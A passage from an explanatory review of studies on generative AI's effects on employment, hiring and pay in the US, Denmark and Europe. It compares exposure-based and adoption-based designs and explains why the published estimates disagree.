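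A result counts as robust to the exposure measure here if every capability-based score gives the same sign, no estimate is far smaller than the reduced size expected for its measure, and older workers show no comparable decline under any score. Researchers have checked the first and third conditions, and the payroll gap meets both, since the top quintile declines under all six measures and the differences among older workers stay small. Nobody has published the gaps and their standard errors for each measure side by side, so the second condition remains unchecked.

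Two further comparisons test whether the result is specific to generative AI. The first repeats the estimate among office jobs only, where the exposure measures disagree most and differences between office and manual work cannot explain the result. The second uses a score for an older technology, such as suitability for machine learning. If that score predicts the decline as well as a score for language models does, the researcher knows which kinds of jobs lost young workers but not which technology, if any, caused the loss.

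## Using actual AI adoption instead of exposure

Two accountancy firms with the same mix of jobs get the same exposure score, even if one has bought AI software and the other has banned it. Adoption studies instead measure which workers or firms use AI, then compare the change in their employment since November 2022 with the change among similar non-users. Both groups can work in the same occupation, so a slump in demand for accountants affects both and drops out of the comparison. However, any effect that AI had on the whole occupation also drops out, and because users chose to use AI, they may differ from non-users in other ways that affect employment.

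### Workers who use chatbots

Denmark has the best data for this design. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, office clerks, journalists and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete answers from 7,000 workplaces. They then linked the answers to government registers of monthly earnings, hours and occupations through December 2024. Their regression is

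Y_it = α_i + Σ_τ λ_τ X_i 1[t = τ] + Σ_τ β_τ A_i 1[t = τ] + ε_it

Y_it is the outcome for worker i in month t, such as log earnings, and α_i is a worker fixed effect. A_i is 1 if the worker has used a chatbot at work. X_i contains the worker's occupation, age, sex and experience, and its coefficients vary by month, so the regression compares users with non-users in the same occupation at the same time. The regression is an event study with November 2022 as the reference month.

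The estimated effect of chatbot use on earnings and hours after November 2022 is close to zero. Daily users, early adopters and people who report saving more than an hour a day show no gain either. Compared with non-users at workplaces that don't encourage chatbots, users earned about 9% more if their employer encouraged chatbot use and about 4% more if it didn't. But each group's lead was just as large before ChatGPT existed.

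Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2%, but their month-by-month estimates only rule out effects larger than 3%. The 2% limit comes from a regression with one estimate per year and a separate linear trend for AI users. That trend is fitted to the whole period, so it absorbs part of any effect that builds up gradually. The same regression shrinks their estimate for moves between occupations from about 4% of a full-time job to 1.3%, so 3% is the safer limit.

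Occupational switching is the one outcome in the registers that changed with chatbot use. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which means that more of them had recently switched into it. The effect was strongest among IT support staff. Chatbots may help people enter jobs they lack the training for, but newcomers may also use chatbots because they are new to the work. Flat trends before ChatGPT make it less likely that users were already more prone to switching, but they don't show whether the chatbot use or the switch came first.

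Chatbot users who switched occupations had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other Danish workers. Most of those other workers stayed in their occupations, and people who change jobs often get a raise, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots. Comparing users who switched with non-users who switched would be more informative.

This part of the study cannot detect displacement because its sample includes only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. The sample leaves out people who had already lost such a job or never got one.

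### Workplaces that encourage chatbots

To study AI's effect on jobs, Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots with those that don't. About 43% encourage it, and these count as adopters. A firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so otherwise similar employers made different choices. A firm's hiring plans could still have influenced whether it encouraged chatbot use.

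Total employment, hiring, departures and the hours of existing staff all changed similarly at the two kinds of workplace. The estimates rule out effects on total employment larger than 2%. At workplaces that took no initiative on chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work, compared with 76% at workplaces that only encouraged their use. Users report saving about 3% of their working hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, the 35-point difference in use would have lowered employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots by only about 1%, too little for the study to detect.

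The test for young workers is more informative. Employment of Danes aged 22 to 25 fell in several exposed occupations, including software development, law and marketing, much as it did in the United States. But their share of employment fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Their share fell by about 0.6 points from a base of about 8%, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of that, or less than a quarter.

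That limit assumes that chatbots had no effect at workplaces that don't encourage them, although at least 41% of the staff there had used one. If the effect is instead proportional to the share of staff who use chatbots, the 0.33-point difference comes from a 35-point difference in use. Moving from no use to universal use could then lower the young share by up to 0.33 ÷ 0.35 = 0.94 points. Average use across all workplaces is about 56%, so chatbots could explain up to 0.53 of the 0.6 points. If the effect is proportional to daily use (18% of staff at workplaces that encourage chatbots and 7% at those that don't), the limit is about 0.35 points.

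These are the largest effects the data allow. The central estimate is close to zero, so the best reading is that adopting workplaces did not cause the Danish decline. But the data do not rule out that chatbots contributed more than a quarter of it.

### When the adoption label is wrong

The same calculation applies to any study that sorts firms into adopters and non-adopters. If AI has one effect wherever people use it, then

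estimated effect = true effect × (share of labelled adopters that use AI − share of labelled non-adopters that use AI)

If the label identified AI users perfectly, the difference in the share of AI users between the two groups would be 1. In the Danish workplace comparison it is about 0.35, so a true effect of −10% would appear as −3.5%.

The measured share of American firms using AI depends on the survey question. The Census Bureau's business survey put it at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, while the Atlanta Fed's *how much firms spending on ai and what will happen to headcounts* (2026) reports 78%. The Census figure counts each firm equally regardless of size, and executives in the Atlanta Fed survey may count any use anywhere in the company.

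Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use a much stricter definition of adoption. They searched 198.8 million American job ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then had a language model pick out ads for people who would build generative AI into the firm's own work. A firm with at least one such ad counts as an adopter. By March 2025, 10,433 of 281,111 firms (3.7%) were adopters, and they accounted for 16% of the jobs in the sample.

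Most of the firms that use AI therefore end up in the comparison group. If 18% of firms used it, about 15% of the labelled non-adopters would be users, and the estimate would be 85% of the true effect. If 78% did, the estimate would be only about 23% of the true effect. Both surveys are later than the job ads, so the share of firms using AI when the ads were posted was probably lower. The formula also assumes that staff using a chatbot on their own has the same effect on jobs as a firm hiring people to install AI, which is doubtful.

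### Opposite results from the same workforce records

Hosseini and Lichtinger track employment with online career profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs. Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. The trend in senior employment did not change. A triple difference, which compares juniors with seniors inside each firm and allows each industry its own trend for each group, also gives a decline of about 9%. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the American payroll data.

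*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) finds the opposite using firms' payments for AI. It links Revelio's profiles to the card and bill payments of 21,559 customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The paper counts a firm as adopting AI from the first of three consecutive months in which it pays AI vendors at least $100. It compares adopters with later adopters in the same sector with similar spending per employee.

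| Study and group | Average size before adoption | Effect on total headcount | Effect on junior headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, firms advertising for AI staff | 546 (average over 2015–2025) | not estimated here | about −9% |
| Kharazian and colleagues, low spenders | 193 | −0.6% (not significant) | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Kharazian and colleagues, high spenders | 27 | +10.2% | +12.0% |

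Differences in the firms and comparison groups could explain why the two studies disagree. The outcome data cannot, because both use Revelio's records. The high spenders are small, and nearly two-thirds are in information, finance or professional services. Across all adopters, 34% had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. If a start-up buys AI tools and hires people after raising money, the hiring would look like an effect of the tools. Comparing it with later adopters doesn't help if those firms also adopt when they raise money.

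The size of the effect supports this explanation. High spenders paid about $34 per employee a month, or roughly $900 for a firm of 27 people. Their estimated gain in headcount is 32% after 18 months and 57%, or about 15 employees, after two years. The two-year estimate is imprecise because few firms had adopted that early, but spending $900 a month is unlikely to have caused growth on that scale.

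The checks on earlier trends are also mixed. For high spenders, 3 of the 11 months before adoption differ significantly from the comparison group, and 8 of 11 do when the comparison is with firms that never adopt. For low spenders, all 11 months differ significantly. The gain is significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media. For low spenders, who are closer in size to the firms that advertise for AI staff, the 95% interval for junior headcount runs from about −5% to +2%. This interval excludes a 9% decline in this sample, but not among other kinds of adopter.

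The 9% decline began in early 2023 and was complete by mid-2024, but more than a third of the adopters posted their first AI ad after June 2024. When Hosseini and Lichtinger date adoption by each firm's own first ad, junior employment begins to fall about two quarters later and is down 8% after eight quarters. Few adopters had been advertising for that long by mid-2024, so an effect with this timing explains only a small part of the 9% decline.

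Some firms probably used AI before they advertised for specialists. Others may have cut hiring in advance. Hosseini and Lichtinger favour this explanation, although their event study shows no significant decline in the eight quarters before the first ad. A different shock may also have affected the same firms. Adopters are five times as large as non-adopters, and 24% of them are in the information industry, compared with 6% of non-adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for industry and find that juniors at adopters do not respond more strongly to interest-rate surprises. Neither check accounts for remote work, which can differ between firms in the same industry. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, find that junior ads in AI-exposed occupations began falling behind senior ads in 2021–22, with no break when ChatGPT appeared, and that exposure to remote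 work accounts for the gap.

Payment records also show firms moving money from freelancers to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) follows Ramp customers that hired freelancers through online marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, before ChatGPT's release. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, these marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, and the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. Stevens ranks firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022. For each dollar that freelance spending fell, AI spending rose by about $0.03 among firms with the highest share and by $0.30 in the middle group.

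That ranking creates a false decline. Suppose a firm usually spends 5% of its budget on freelancers but spent 20% that quarter on a new website. It counts as highly dependent, and its share then falls back to 5% even if AI has no effect. Stevens reports that the most dependent firms' freelance share was already significantly different in late 2021, which is a warning sign. If half of the fall had nothing to do with AI, the $0.03 would become $0.06. The study also covers contractors, not employees, and omits AI bought from Google or Microsoft, so it is better evidence of how firms' budgets changed than of the rate at which AI replaces workers.

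### False zeros and false effects

The table uses invented numbers to show how the main problems distort the comparison between adopters and non-adopters. Each group starts with 100 junior jobs and, without AI, would stay at 100 unless the row gives another figure.

| What happens | Adopters | Non-adopters | Estimated effect | Junior jobs AI really removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters replace ten juniors | 90 | 100 | −10 | 10 |
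| Every firm leaves ten junior jobs unfilled because it expects AI to do the work | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| AI removes a tenth of junior jobs where people use it, and half of the "non-adopters" use it | 90 | 95 | −5 | 15 |
| Growing firms adopt, would have reached 110, and replace ten juniors | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Firms already cutting juniors adopt, and AI changes nothing | 90 | 100 | −10 | 0 |
| Adopters replace ten juniors but take customers, and ten junior jobs, from the others | 100 | 90 | +10 | 10 |

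If firms hire less because they expect to use AI, the comparison falsely shows no effect only if non-adopters also hold back. If only adopters do, the comparison can still detect the loss, as long as the baseline predates the hiring slowdown. Such anticipation is plausible, since American executives expect AI to reduce their headcount by 1.2% over three years, according to the Atlanta Fed, though that is a small cut spread over many firms. Anticipation can also create a false gain in the spending study, because current adopters appear to grow faster if firms that plan to buy AI next year delay hiring until then.

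Selection can bias the estimate in either direction. In the payment data, growing firms adopt sooner, which hides job losses from AI or makes AI appear to add jobs. Firms under pressure to cut costs may also adopt sooner, which would make AI appear to reduce jobs. Earlier trends reveal selection only if it began before adoption, so they don't show the effect of a funding round or cost-cutting plan that arrives along with the AI tools.

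When adopters take business from competitors, the effect is harder to detect because it changes the comparison group. Humlum and Vestergaard address this with a model in which firms compete for customers and workers. Every term in their formula for the effect on non-adopters multiplies an estimated effect on adopters, so if adopters' employment and earnings did not change, the spillover is also close to zero. This addresses the concern about lost customers well, but it does not cover a hiring freeze across a whole occupation, because in the model AI affects a firm only once its workers use it.

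They also find that the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours worked in Denmark. That rules out a large loss of jobs in those occupations overall, but employment among young workers could still have fallen sharply, because the share covers all ages.

### Whether the Danish zero contradicts the American gap

The exposure design measures the whole fall in young people's jobs in an exposed occupation, including any part caused by shocks other than AI. The adoption design measures only the extra fall at employers that adopted AI. In Denmark, young people's jobs in exposed occupations fell by about the same amount at employers that adopted AI and those that didn't. The Danish study therefore reproduces the pattern behind the American 19% gap and tests whether employers' adoption of AI explains it.

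The Danish evidence counts against the explanation that firms adopt chatbots and then need fewer juniors, for the first two years after ChatGPT. It cannot tell us whether the decline has nothing to do with AI or whether employers in general stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. Humlum and Vestergaard mention both possibilities.

The Danish data also end in December 2024, and the American gap kept widening after that. An estimate of zero effect from 2024 is weak evidence about firms that now hand tasks to AI agents. The differences between Danish and American institutions are a less serious concern, because hiring and firing costs are similar in the two countries.

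Hosseini and Lichtinger's result is the main evidence that adoption itself reduces junior hiring in the United States. It could be compatible with Humlum and Vestergaard's null result in Denmark, since a firm that recruits staff to install AI has gone further in adopting it than one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot. But Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided their own chatbot and training, and found no detectable effect on young workers' share in those either.

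Researchers could test the effect of AI adoption more directly by linking the payroll records to firms' AI use. They could compare the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs at firms that use AI heavily with the gap at firms that hardly use it, dating use by payments or software logs rather than job ads. If adopters are replacing juniors with AI, the gap should be wider at the heavy users and should widen after they adopt. A gap of the same size in both groups would suggest that it comes from expectations about AI or from causes other than AI. A survey of hiring plans from before each firm adopted would help distinguish between these two explanations.

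## Why published estimates disagree

By late 2026, economists had published estimates in which generative AI raised or reduced employment, raised or reduced pay, or had no measurable effect. Most studied the United States and compared jobs more and less exposed to AI before and after November 2022. The results differ mainly because researchers measured different outcomes, for different people, up to different dates.

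Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, found that output grew faster in American industries more exposed to AI, and so did employment where AI needs a person working alongside it. In an article for ProMarket, they put the overall employment gain at 3.9% for each standard deviation of exposure. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found lower pay in exposed occupations but no detectable change in employment, while Chen and colleagues found higher pay. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, followed American graduates through August 2026 and found no significant rise in their unemployment relative to other groups. For Britain, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) compares the number of job ads with the number employers would have posted if hiring patterns from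 before ChatGPT had continued. The table also includes results from Hartley and colleagues, Ahn and Carollo, and Massenkoff and McCrory's report for Anthropic.

| Study | Country and data | Outcome | Exposure measure | What it compares | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makridis and Johnston | US, records of over 95% of employers | Employment, all ages | Task scores averaged over each industry's pre-pandemic jobs | Industries within states | 2017–2024 | +3.9% per standard deviation |
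| Azar and colleagues | US, yearly employer survey | Median hourly pay | Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues | Occupations in the same industry | 2018–2025 | −4.9% from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
| Azar and colleagues | US, online career profiles | Starting pay in new positions | Same ratings | Occupations in the same firm | 2018–June 2026 | −10.8% from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
| Chen and colleagues | US, CPS | Weekly earnings | Share of tasks that appear in Claude conversations | Occupations above and below median exposure | 2010–August 2025 | +$89 in 2010 prices |
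| Hartley and colleagues | US, CPS | Monthly moves from work to unemployment | β, converted to predicted adoption | 85 occupation groups | 2021–November 2025 | +0.14 points per ten points of adoption (not significant) |
| Anthropic | US, CPS | Job starts, ages 22 to 25 | Observed exposure | Top quartile and zero-exposure occupations | After ChatGPT, against 2022 | −14% |
| Ahn and Carollo | US, CPS | Natural rate of unemployment | β, with AI adoption by industry | Each group with its own earlier trend | Late 2022 to mid-2026 | +0.2 points |
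| Fairlie and Wu | US, CPS | Unemployment of recent graduates | None in the main comparison | Older graduates and young people without degrees | To August 2026 | No significant rise |
| *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* | UK, job ads | Number of ads | The paper's own task index | Actual ads and the earlier pattern | To the second quarter of 2025 | −5.5% |

### What the null results leave open

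The last column mixes percentages, dollars and percentage points, so readers have to convert the estimates before comparing them. A convenient common unit is the move from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure. In Azar and colleagues' employer-survey data, that is an increase of about 0.6 on the 0-to-1 exposure scale.

Hartley and colleagues use ratings from the same source. They estimate that a full unit of exposure raises the monthly chance of moving from work to unemployment by 0.465 percentage points (standard error 0.404). Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.28 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.75. Only about 1.1% of workers make that move in an average month, so the upper end would raise job loss in highly exposed occupations by about two-thirds. The true upper end is probably somewhat lower, because scores vary less across their broad occupation groups. Even so, the interval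 is too wide to support their conclusion that they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear.

Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment test has a similar limit. They estimate that it could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, but only about 3% of workers in the top exposure quartile are unemployed, so that group's unemployment rate could rise by a quarter without the test detecting it.

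Ahn and Carollo estimate something different, a change for the whole economy. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate that remains once the ups and downs of the business cycle are removed. They work it out from the trends in two monthly flows:

unemployment rate = job-loss rate ÷ (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

With invented numbers, if 1.5% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 4.8%. If the job-finding rate slips to 28.7%, unemployment settles at 5.0%, so a small decline in job finding is enough to produce the reported 0.2-point increase. The researchers attribute the increase to weaker job finding among workers with high exposure and adoption, and they stress the uncertainty. This calculation cannot show whether AI caused the weaker job finding, because a lasting hiring slump in office work would give the same result.

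### Everyone or only the young

Orr and colleagues found a five-point fall in employment among graduates from the most exposed majors. If those majors produce a tenth of all graduates and the others are unaffected, the fall across all graduates would be half a point.

Fairlie and Wu look for such an effect in the unemployment rate of all recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. If the survey reached 1,000 of them and 8% were unemployed, the sampling standard error would be about 0.9 points, which is larger than the effect. Their null result is therefore poor evidence about computer science graduates. It is good evidence that graduate unemployment did not surge that summer, which they argue may have been the first when workplace AI was widespread enough to affect graduates.

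Another problem is that one of Fairlie and Wu's comparison groups consists of young people without degrees. In the payroll data, young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that need no degree, so the comparison may remove part of AI's effect. Fairlie and Wu do address a common gap well by adding people who say they want a job but are not looking for one. This raises graduate unemployment by nearly two points, but they still find no significant increase in summer 2026.

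Some unemployed people have no exposure score. Ahn and Carollo report that the unemployment rate rose by 0.7 percentage points between November 2022 and May 2026, and that people without a score, nearly all of them new to the labour force, accounted for about 0.2 points of the rise. Comparisons of unemployment by occupation therefore leave out more than a quarter of the increase, unless the researcher guesses which occupations these people would have entered. Ahn and Carollo base their guesses on each person's age group, education and similar characteristics.

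"Young" and "junior" are also different groups. Azar and colleagues found that by 2026, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure lowered starting pay by 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no significant change in senior ones. But within junior positions, pay fell at every age, and the estimated drop was largest for workers over 40. A study that looks only at young workers would miss the older ones in junior positions.

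### Job ads, hires and headcounts

Employers can stop advertising jobs within a week, but their headcount falls only as people leave. Measures that respond faster should therefore show larger early changes. The first studies after ChatGPT's release used online freelance marketplaces, where each project is a new hire and clients can stop buying at once. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues) summarises several of these studies as showing falling demand for work that AI can replace and rising demand for skills that complement it. These studies were useful early evidence, but a drop in freelance commissions for product descriptions is a poor guide to whether employers will dismiss salaried copywriters.

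Azar and colleagues' results show how hiring can fall while employment does not. In the career-profile data, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure lowered the share of workers leaving their employer each year by 3.0 points, from about 16% to 13% (an 18.6% drop). If headcount stayed level, firms hired about 13 people per 100 workers instead of 16, and a study that measured only employment would find no effect.

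Almost all of the decline in departures came from fewer people moving directly to another employer. Moves into lasting non-employment did not change significantly. This fits a labour market in which exposed workers keep their jobs but have fewer openings elsewhere. It does not show whether AI reduced those openings or firms were cautious for other reasons.

The employer survey that Azar and colleagues use for headcounts is also slow to show changes, because each year's figures combine answers collected over three years. Their null result for employment in 2025 therefore covers a period that began in late 2022.

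Massenkoff and McCrory measured new jobs directly. About 2% of workers aged 22 to 25 start a job in a zero-exposure occupation each month, and that share has held steady. The share starting jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point from 2024. The 14% average decline is only just statistically significant, and they found no decline among older workers. The first version of the chart had the two groups' labels reversed, so some readers may remember the opposite result. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart on 8 March 2026.

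### A gain in industries and a loss in occupations

Makridis and Johnston find a 3.9% gain, while the study using payroll data finds a decline. The two studies differ in age group, unit of comparison and baseline date, among other choices.

Age accounts for part of the difference. Tucker also compared industries within states, but counted only workers aged 22 to 24, and found a 12% decline in the most exposed quintile. The unit of comparison therefore does not by itself explain why some studies find gains and others find losses.

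Both results can hold in the same place. For example, a hypothetical industry in one state has 1,000 employees, of whom 70 are young. If the number of young employees falls by 8, or 11%, while the number of other employees rises by 47, or 5%, total employment grows to 1,039, a gain of 3.9%.

Age cannot explain the whole difference, because the payroll records also cover older workers. In those records, employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed occupations from November 2022, slightly less than the 6% growth for the whole sample. The industry data do not show this gap.

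Makridis and Johnston attribute the disagreement to their data, which include new firms and everyone an expanding industry hires, in any occupation. If an insurer uses AI to win customers, it may hire drivers and caretakers as well as analysts. The industry study counts them all as growth in an exposed industry, while an occupation study counts the drivers and caretakers as growth in the comparison group. The payroll sample also leaves out firms founded after January 2021. These differences are a good reason to expect a more positive result from industry data.

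The baseline is the bigger problem. Makridis and Johnston find that the gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and credit business tools such as GitHub Copilot, the marketing software Jasper and Microsoft applications built on an earlier language model. But Copilot did not go on sale until June 2022, and few workers used generative AI in 2021. The estimated gain reached about 10% per standard deviation by 2024, but it is hard to believe that these tools were already raising an industry's output noticeably in 2021. A difference that began that early looks more like a pre-trend.

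The choice of baseline year can reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose employment in exposed industries rose 5 points relative to other industries between 2019 and 2022, then fell 1 point by 2024. An estimate with a 2019 baseline would show a gain of 4 points, while one with a 2022 baseline would show a loss of 1 point. Publishing the industry estimates for each year relative to 2022 would show how much of the change came after ChatGPT's release.

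Makridis and Johnston compare the same industry across states, such as oil in Texas and oil in Oklahoma, after removing changes common to each state and to each industry. Those common changes don't explain why an industry grew faster from 2021 in states where it had more office staff. One possible explanation is that companies moved head offices and remote staff to particular states during the pandemic, which would raise both an industry's office employment and its output there.

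Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, repeated the exercise with workers' own reports of using AI. State-industry pairs where workers reported more use had stronger output growth after 2020 and higher employment, although the employment differences were imprecisely estimated. The output pattern disappeared when they measured AI use by industry alone, from a survey of firms. They rightly call the results descriptive, because they measured AI use in 2025 and early 2026, and growing industries may have adopted more AI by then.

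The industry study and the payroll study also both suggest that AI's effect on employment depends on whether it works with people or on its own. Makridis and Johnston find employment gains only where AI needs human collaboration and no significant effect where it can work alone. In the payroll data, young workers lost ground in occupations where people hand tasks over to the chatbot.

### Pay up by $89 or down by 4.9%

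Chen et al. and Azar et al. both studied American pay through 2025, but one estimated a positive effect and the other a negative one. For someone earning $900 a week, a gain of $89 is about 10%.

A change in how the CPS records high earnings probably accounts for part of that gain. Until April 2024, the survey recorded everyone earning above $2,884 a week as earning $2,884. Since then, it has recorded the highest earners at the average for the top 3%. Chen and colleagues mention the change but do not describe a correction for it.

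Suppose that 8% of exposed workers and 2% of others earn more than the old limit of $2,884 a week, and that these high earners average $4,500. The new rule then adds 0.08 × $1,616 = $129 to average weekly earnings in exposed jobs and $32 in the others, so exposed workers appear to gain $97 relative to everyone else even if nobody gets a raise. In 2010 prices, averaged over all the months since ChatGPT's release, that is about $35 of the estimated $89 gain. The shares are hypothetical, but the new rule will push the estimate up if exposed occupations have more very high earners. Chen and colleagues also find that exposed workers' earnings rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025.

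The loss of junior workers, by contrast, explains very little. If young workers hold 7.4% of exposed jobs and earn 40% less than average, a 19% fall in their number raises average pay by only about 0.6%, or $5 on a weekly wage of $900.

The 4.9% decline also depends on the method. Azar and colleagues weight the data so that exposure is less closely related to an occupation's other characteristics, such as how easily people can do the work from home. Averaged over 2023 to 2025, their main estimate is a decline of 4.6%. Without the weights it is about 1.3%, and with weights calculated differently it is about 6.8%. Azar and colleagues also cluster the standard errors by industry, although exposure varies by occupation, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

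The two studies also compare different workers. Azar and colleagues use only office-based sectors, such as finance and professional services, and compare occupations within the same industry. Chen and colleagues compare occupations across the whole economy, so a strong period for technology or finance raises pay in exposed jobs relative to the rest. Azar and colleagues' comparison removes industry-wide pay rises of that kind.

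None of these choices fully explains why the estimates differ in sign, because the smallest version of Azar and colleagues' estimate is still negative and Chen and colleagues' is still positive after correction. A small relative decline in pay is more likely, since the limit on high earnings does not affect median pay and payroll records show slower pay growth for people who stayed in exposed jobs. The 10.8% fall in starting pay is less certain because it relies on pay that the data company estimates with a model, although advertised pay also fell, by 8.7%. In the payroll records, starting pay for young hires was not clearly related to exposure.

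### Other countries and later dates

Several European results resemble the American pattern. The ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that employment is falling among Germans starting their careers in exposed occupations, while total employment is stable. In Britain, the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink found fewer new hires, lower salaries and fewer junior staff in exposed firms, mainly in high-wage industries and occupations. He suggested in an interview that firms may be holding back on hiring because they are unsure whether they will need the people, not because AI has already replaced them (Singh, 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*).

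Bagnoli and colleagues compared large American and European firms using online career profiles through October 2025. Early-career employment fell more in exposed jobs in both regions, and by similar amounts once they removed firm-wide shocks. The result is harder to interpret because they measured exposure by the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks, which may partly reflect the job losses it is meant to predict. This measure's rank correlation with β is only 0.58. They also cite a Finnish study that found no distinguishable effect on employment or wages in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

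The shared pattern makes an explanation specific to American employers or tax law less likely. Higher interest rates remain a possible explanation, since central banks across Europe also raised them in 2022.

Estimates for the same country can differ because their data end at different dates. The Economic Innovation Group found that between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and 0.94 in the least exposed. With a later end date, SIEPR found increases of 0.77 and 0.85 points. The gap in favor of exposed workers shrank from 0.64 to 0.08 points, although the two studies may have ranked occupations differently.

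Later data also include new shocks, some of which would hide an effect of AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers among the ways occupations differ. Both matter most for factory, farm and construction work, which AI exposure scores rank low. If AI lowers employment by 8 points in exposed jobs while tariffs lower it by 3 points in the comparison group, the difference-in-differences estimate shows a drop of only 5 points.

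### Questions to ask about a new estimate

1. Who is missing from the outcome, such as people who never had a job?
2. Does it measure ads, hires, departures or headcount? A fall in hiring and a stable headcount can both be true.
3. What share of the sample could AI plausibly have affected? Multiply the expected effect on that group by its share, and compare the result with the standard error.
4. What is the estimate from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure, and how large is its upper limit relative to the normal rate? A change of half a point is small for an employment rate and enormous for monthly job loss.
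5. Which period is the baseline? If the effect begins before late 2022, look for the same estimate measured from 2022.
6. When do the data end, and did the survey change its questions, weights or limits on recorded pay before then?
7. Do the standard errors reflect the number of separate exposure scores, or only the number of firms, states or industries?
8. How far does the estimate move with other weights, another exposure measure or another sample rule? If the authors report only one version, assume that the true uncertainty is larger than the interval.
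9. Which other shocks hit the comparison group? They can hide an effect as easily as create one.
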